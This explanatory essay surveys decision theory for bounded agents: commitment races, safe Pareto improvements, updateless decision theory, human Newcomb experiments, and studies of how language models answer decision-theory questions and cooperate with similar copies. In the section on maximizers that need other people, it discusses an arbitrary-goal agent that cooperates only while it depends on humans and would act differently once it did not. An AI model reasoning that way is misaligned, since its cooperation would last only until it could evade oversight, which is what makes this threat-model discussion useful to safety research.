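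Suppose a driver committed to going straight because it thought 80% of other drivers were updateful and the remaining 20% had committed. It then realizes that some drivers might wait, share a coin with anyone else who waits, and crash into anyone who committed early. If it had thought of them at the start, it would have put them at 20% of all drivers and cut the share of ordinary updateful drivers to 60%. Committing is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and waiting is still worth 5.2, so the driver withdraws its commitment. If it had only learned that the car in front had also committed, it would have kept going.

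This is stricter than Demski's Eventual Learning, which lets all evidence affect the agent after a delay. The stricter approach protects an agent from its early ignorance, but only if the new idea arrives before the crash. The agent also needs to distinguish a new possibility from new evidence about an old one. This is hard when it learns by thinking, because a consequence of its old beliefs may be something it had never considered. An opponent might also exploit the agent by offering it ideas that would make it back down.

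Soto doesn't think the proposal removes the trade-off. He sees it as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given current knowledge of game theory, and he notes that people still dispute whether it can achieve more. One commenter defends it as a standard of rational choice. If an agent knows a specific reason why others would punish its open-minded policy, the policy can itself recommend stopping. If it knows of no such reason, expecting harm would be arbitrary. This answers the charge that the standard defeats itself, but an agent can still come to harm for a reason it hasn't thought of.

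### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. It makes the results of a conflict less bad without resolving the conflict itself. For example, the drivers might agree that whenever both would have gone straight, they will stage a token collision in which each loses 1 instead of 10. They don't have to agree on who should have swerved.

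In the population where a quarter of drivers commit, one meeting in sixteen ends in a crash. Replacing each crash with a token collision saves each driver 9 points in those meetings, so the average payoff rises from 5 to about 5.6.

The drivers have to keep acting as though a crash had a payoff of −10. If they acted on the new payoff of −1, committing would be worth 10*u* − (1 − *u*), which is better than waiting whenever *u* is above about 43%. More drivers would commit until only 43% waited. A third of meetings would then end in a token collision, and the average payoff would drop to about 3.7, lower than before the agreement. The drivers therefore need some way to bind themselves to their old behaviour and to check that others have done the same.

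Agents can also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might propose collisions in which each driver loses 1, and another a settlement in which it loses nothing and its opponent loses 5. Both are better for everyone than a crash, but choosing between them is another bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

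Soto mentions them as something people could teach a new AI if they saw it about to make a naive commitment, since he is fairly sure this knowledge is safe. This would require the builders to notice in time. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will find it easy to coordinate from the start without falling into commitment races.

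## How agents short of superintelligence differ from the ideal

UDT assumes that an agent knows its own program, so working out how its choice is linked to a predictor's forecast is a mathematical problem, even if the agent lacks the time to solve it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that people can't read their own programs and asks how they are supposed to reason about these links. He lists this among several problems that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved.

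### Guessing at a link nobody can compute

A person can only estimate the link between their choice and the prediction from evidence such as the predictor's record, which can mislead. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem, with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, has been right about 90% of people. If she is equally accurate whatever people choose, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. But perhaps 90% of people take one box and she predicts "one box" for everybody. Her record is the same, yet the opaque box is always full, so taking both gets $1,000 more. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if her chance of filling the box is more than 0.1 percentage points higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers, and that difference can't be worked out from her overall record.

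*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018) raises the related worry that a real predictor will be better at forecasting some decision procedures than others. Writers often model an imperfect predictor as perfect most of the time and random otherwise, which ignores this difference. Even a predictor who has an agent's source code may not know exactly what the agent has observed. The best procedure for a real agent might therefore depend mostly on things other than how well the procedure does against ideal predictors.

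In the comments, Gordon Worley doubted that approximations would keep the ideal's merits, because they aim at features that real agents can't achieve. When Chris_Leong asked him to explain, Worley replied that he had been confused and no longer had reasons for concern. The 5-and-10 problem supports the doubt better, because its proof-searching agent was an attempt to approximate UDT and it takes the $5.

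People can't read each other's programs either. Dai's list includes a population of UDT agents with a few causal agents among them, where nobody can tell which are which. Suppose random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If 5% are causal agents, UDT agents average 1.9 by cooperating and would average 1 if they all defected, so they cooperate. The causal agents defect and average 2.9. If agents copy whoever does better, causal agents will spread until they make up half the population, and beyond that point the UDT agents do better to defect too.

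### Maximizers that still need other people

Limited agents often cooperate without working through updateless decision theory. Jessica Taylor argues that even an agent that maximizes an arbitrary goal behaves in familiar ways while it is short of superintelligence, because it depends on others.

Her main example is Fnargl, an alien from an older thought experiment who wants to leave Earth after a thousand years with as much gold as possible. Nobody can harm him and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, but he has no other powers and can't even walk. He gets more gold by letting people run a normal economy and taxing it than by sending everyone to the mines, because miners need food and shovels, and they would dig more with mechanical diggers, which somebody has to design and build. He also wants fair courts and predictable taxes, because frightened people produce less.

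Suppose farmers grow crops worth 100 tonnes of gold each year if they expect a 20% tax, and 5 tonnes if they expect to lose everything. After a good harvest, Fnargl could seize all 100 tonnes instead of 20. But over ten years he would get only 145 tonnes, compared with 200 from the tax. He keeps to the tax because he needs next year's harvest.

A ruler who taxes the harvest each year instead of seizing it seems to be following a policy, but an updateful ruler would do the same until the last year. He would then seize the crops because he has no later harvest to protect. Farmers who foresee this grow only 5 tonnes. An updateless ruler whose farmers can predict him keeps to the tax to the end and collects 20 tonnes. An organisation that keeps its rules is therefore only weak evidence of updatelessness, since organisations usually have a reputation or a future relationship to protect. Nesov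 excluded both from counterfactual mugging.

Taylor finds the same pattern in real institutions. Corporations pursue profit and, where the law constrains them, mostly do so by selling things people want. Competitive sports have little value beyond themselves, but they lead people to develop training methods that others can use. Bitcoin rewards computers for solving otherwise useless puzzles, which encourages people to build computing hardware that can do other work. A simple goal also helps people coordinate, because everyone can judge decisions by the same measure. Outsiders can then partly predict what an organisation will do, which is some substitute for reading its program.

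Taylor acknowledges that the example has limits. Fnargl relies on people for information, and they have good reason to deceive him. She also regards the claim that his interests match ours as speculative. She doesn't extend it to a superintelligence, which could pursue its goal without human help and would want to stop people from competing with it for resources.

One reader replies that shared intermediate aims hide differences in values until power becomes very unequal. A ruler who wants gold and one who wants his subjects to flourish might both build roads and courts for centuries. The difference would show only when one of them could replace his subjects with machines. On this view, if an agent behaves well while it needs us, we learn little about what it would do if it didn't. Another reader doubts the corporate example even now, since companies can lobby to change the laws meant to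 constrain them.

### When thinking changes what an agent wants

UDT treats an agent's prior and its utility function as separate. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that the two can't be cleanly separated in limited agents. Her thesis is that goals change with intelligence but don't all end up the same. She therefore rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which claims that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it, and the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence increases.

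One argument is that a limited agent can't calculate exact probabilities and expected utilities, so its preferences will be partly inconsistent. As it becomes more capable, it tends to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. Someone who prefers a sure $1 million in one pair of lotteries and a chance of $5 million in the other could become consistent by changing either preference, but either change would alter what they want.

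Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling a world's prior changes an updateless agent's choices in the same way as doubling the utilities in that world. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that an observer can't separate beliefs from values by watching choices, but a designer could still store the two separately.

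Her argument from logical induction is closer to the proposals for finite agents. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and an inductor's prices for them can settle at many values. These statements resemble goals, which evidence doesn't determine either. But an agent can't easily tell in advance which statements these are, and the inductor keeps adjusting their prices to make them consistent with others. If a designer adds symbols for utility to the inductor's language, the inductor's judgements of how good outcomes are will change in the same way as it runs.

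UDT assumes that an agent's early and late selves want the same things and differ only in what they know. If further thought also changes what the agent values, a policy chosen by the early self may serve aims that the later self no longer has. The tiling proofs of Demski and colleagues use one utility function throughout, so they don't cover this case.

Goals also depend on how an agent describes the world. "Paperclip" is clear to someone who thinks in terms of offices and bent wire, but it may not correspond to anything definite in a more accurate physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new description, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one. Human brains look even less like a fixed set of values combined with beliefs, because people revise their values by talking and reflecting.

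Taylor doesn't claim mathematical rigour. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees, but says she isn't sure what that number measures. Dai replied that the thesis changes little in practice, because if superintelligences can still end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 restatement, accepts Taylor's thesis and adds that competition favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new description of the world and resist changes that would make it more adaptable, so it may lose to rivals that don't have to do this. The post predicts that agents will become more intelligent, but not that they will be kind to humans. The main difficulty it acknowledges is that an agent might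 win early and shut out competition before its goal has had time to change. It also says that if more capable models kept their literal training goals as their understanding of the world changed, this would be evidence against its view.

One critic argues that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few clever ones. The post's author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply is stronger for ants than for programs, which could adapt much faster. Other critics say that few people ever defended the claim under attack, or that it would have no implications for AI safety if it were false.

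### People who believe they have been predicted

Experiments can show how limited agents act when somebody claims to have predicted their choices. Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people for *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (2026). Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box; otherwise it was empty. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but the researchers didn't tell them how accurate the system was.

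| Study | Who or what set the contents | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI prediction | 41% |
| 1 | random wheel | 26% |
| 2 | AI prediction, after exchanging messages with an AI | 42% |
| 2 | AI prediction, no messages | 45% |
| 2 | random process, with or without a displayed draw | 15% |

Across the two studies, AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. But in the random conditions, where a wheel set the contents, between 15% and 26% of people still left the $1 behind, which no standard decision theory recommends. One-boxing in the other conditions may therefore not always reflect a decision theory.

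The AI was not actually predicting anything, so every participant who took one box earned $1 less than they would have by taking both. In the AI conditions, about 43% of participants took one box. Their choice lowers average earnings by 43% if box B is always empty and by 11% if it is always full, compared with everyone taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theory doesn't obviously explain the choices. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking one box is worth 3*a* dollars and taking both is worth 4 − 3*a*, so one-boxing is better only when *a* is above two thirds. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes taking both worth $2.14 and taking one worth $1.86. Some individuals may have been confident enough to one-box on evidential grounds, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the estimates of one-boxers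 and two-boxers. They suggest that people also feel a need to act as they expected to act, so that the prediction and the choice seem linked.

The third study used imagined situations, such as a job interview. People made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did, so the effect is not specific to AI.

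In the fourth study, 201 people made the original choice five times and saw the result after each round. When the AI always predicted two boxes, the share taking one box fell from about half to 31%, so the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. When it always predicted one box, that share stayed stable, even though taking both would have earned $4 instead of $3 every time. An agent that learned only from rewards would eventually take both boxes in either case, but five rounds may be too few to expect this of people.

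These results show that believing in a predictor changes what people do. They don't show that anyone follows UDT, because participants couldn't see into box B, and in that case an updateful evidential agent would make the same choice as an updateless one.

### Language models told that they are alike

Language models come closer than people to the situation Dai had in mind. Two instances of one model run the same calculation, although neither can inspect its own billions of parameters. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

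When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, defected at a similarity score of 0% and cooperated every time at 100%, with full cooperation beginning between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of answers at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. With only ten answers, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

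The better move depends on how a model interprets the score. Suppose the score is 60% and the payoffs are 2, 1, 3 and 0, as above. If the other player has a 60% chance of making the same move and otherwise makes the opposite one, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1.8. If the other player instead copies the move 60% of the time and otherwise defects, cooperating is still worth 1.2 but defecting is worth only 1. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in the models' written reasoning, and the second was more common.

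They also propose an equilibrium for similar agents. Both players use a strategy *s*, and each considers switching to *s′*, expecting the other to switch as well with probability *b* and otherwise to stay with *s*. The pair is in equilibrium if, for every *s′*,

$$u(s,s)\ \ge\ u\big(s',\ b\,s'+(1-b)\,s\big)$$

When *b* = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* = 1, each player chooses for both, as exact copies would. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* is at least one half.

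The guarantee is weaker with more players. With *n* players whose payoffs span a range *R*, an equilibrium can fall short of the best common strategy by at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹). When *b* is 0.9, this limit is 10% of the range for two players and 61% for ten. The models also cooperated much less in a game with more than two players.

Some of the models' cooperation depended little on an accurate estimate of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. An agent that computed its real link to the other player would ignore such changes in wording.

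### What a model says it believes

Researchers also ask models about decision theory directly. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, separates knowing what a theory recommends from agreeing with it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first group right. So the strongest models can work out what each theory recommends in problems of this kind, but their answers to the first group don't show which recommendation they would follow.

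More capable models tend to have attitudes that favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported this pattern in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The evaluation provides very little evidence about updatelessness. According to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, it leaves out functional decision theory because the questions require only basic familiarity with the subject.

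Emery Cooper looked at the questions where Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer, and set aside 16 whose wording made them hard to interpret. Only two of the rest distinguished updateful from updateless evidential reasoning. One of the 16 was about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that their program will learn to act as a causal agent would. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a "causal" answer, but a model could say that without accepting causal decision theory.

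*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a June 2025 post reporting informal tests, found that all the major LLMs it tested endorsed taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But its pilot results suggested that models cooperated with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box. The two problems have the same structure, so the models may partly be repeating familiar answers to Newcomb's problem. The post also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

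*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an exploration from early 2026, covers both Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion, in which a condition causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. Models took one box in the first problem and chose to smoke in the second. A simple evidential agent would avoid smoking because it is a sign of cancer, so the combination fits functional or updateless decision theory better. But both answers are common in discussions that the models may have read during training.

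Training can also change the answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average.

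Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate and score about 0.47 each, while the four that defect score 1.6 each. The average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely until nearly every response defects and scores about 0. If all 16 had cooperated, each would have scored 1. The method rewards the better individual response even though the model would do best by always cooperating. UDT 1.1 avoids this mistake by comparing policies instead of single actions.

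After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory in open-ended questions. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal and two moved the other way. According to the note, the environment was highly simplified, and companies are unlikely to train their models on problems this close to the twin dilemma. The experiment shows that training of this kind can affect a model's stated views, but not how much ordinary training does so.

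Those views also depended on the question. After training, Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, which it had never done before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi still answered no all 20 times.
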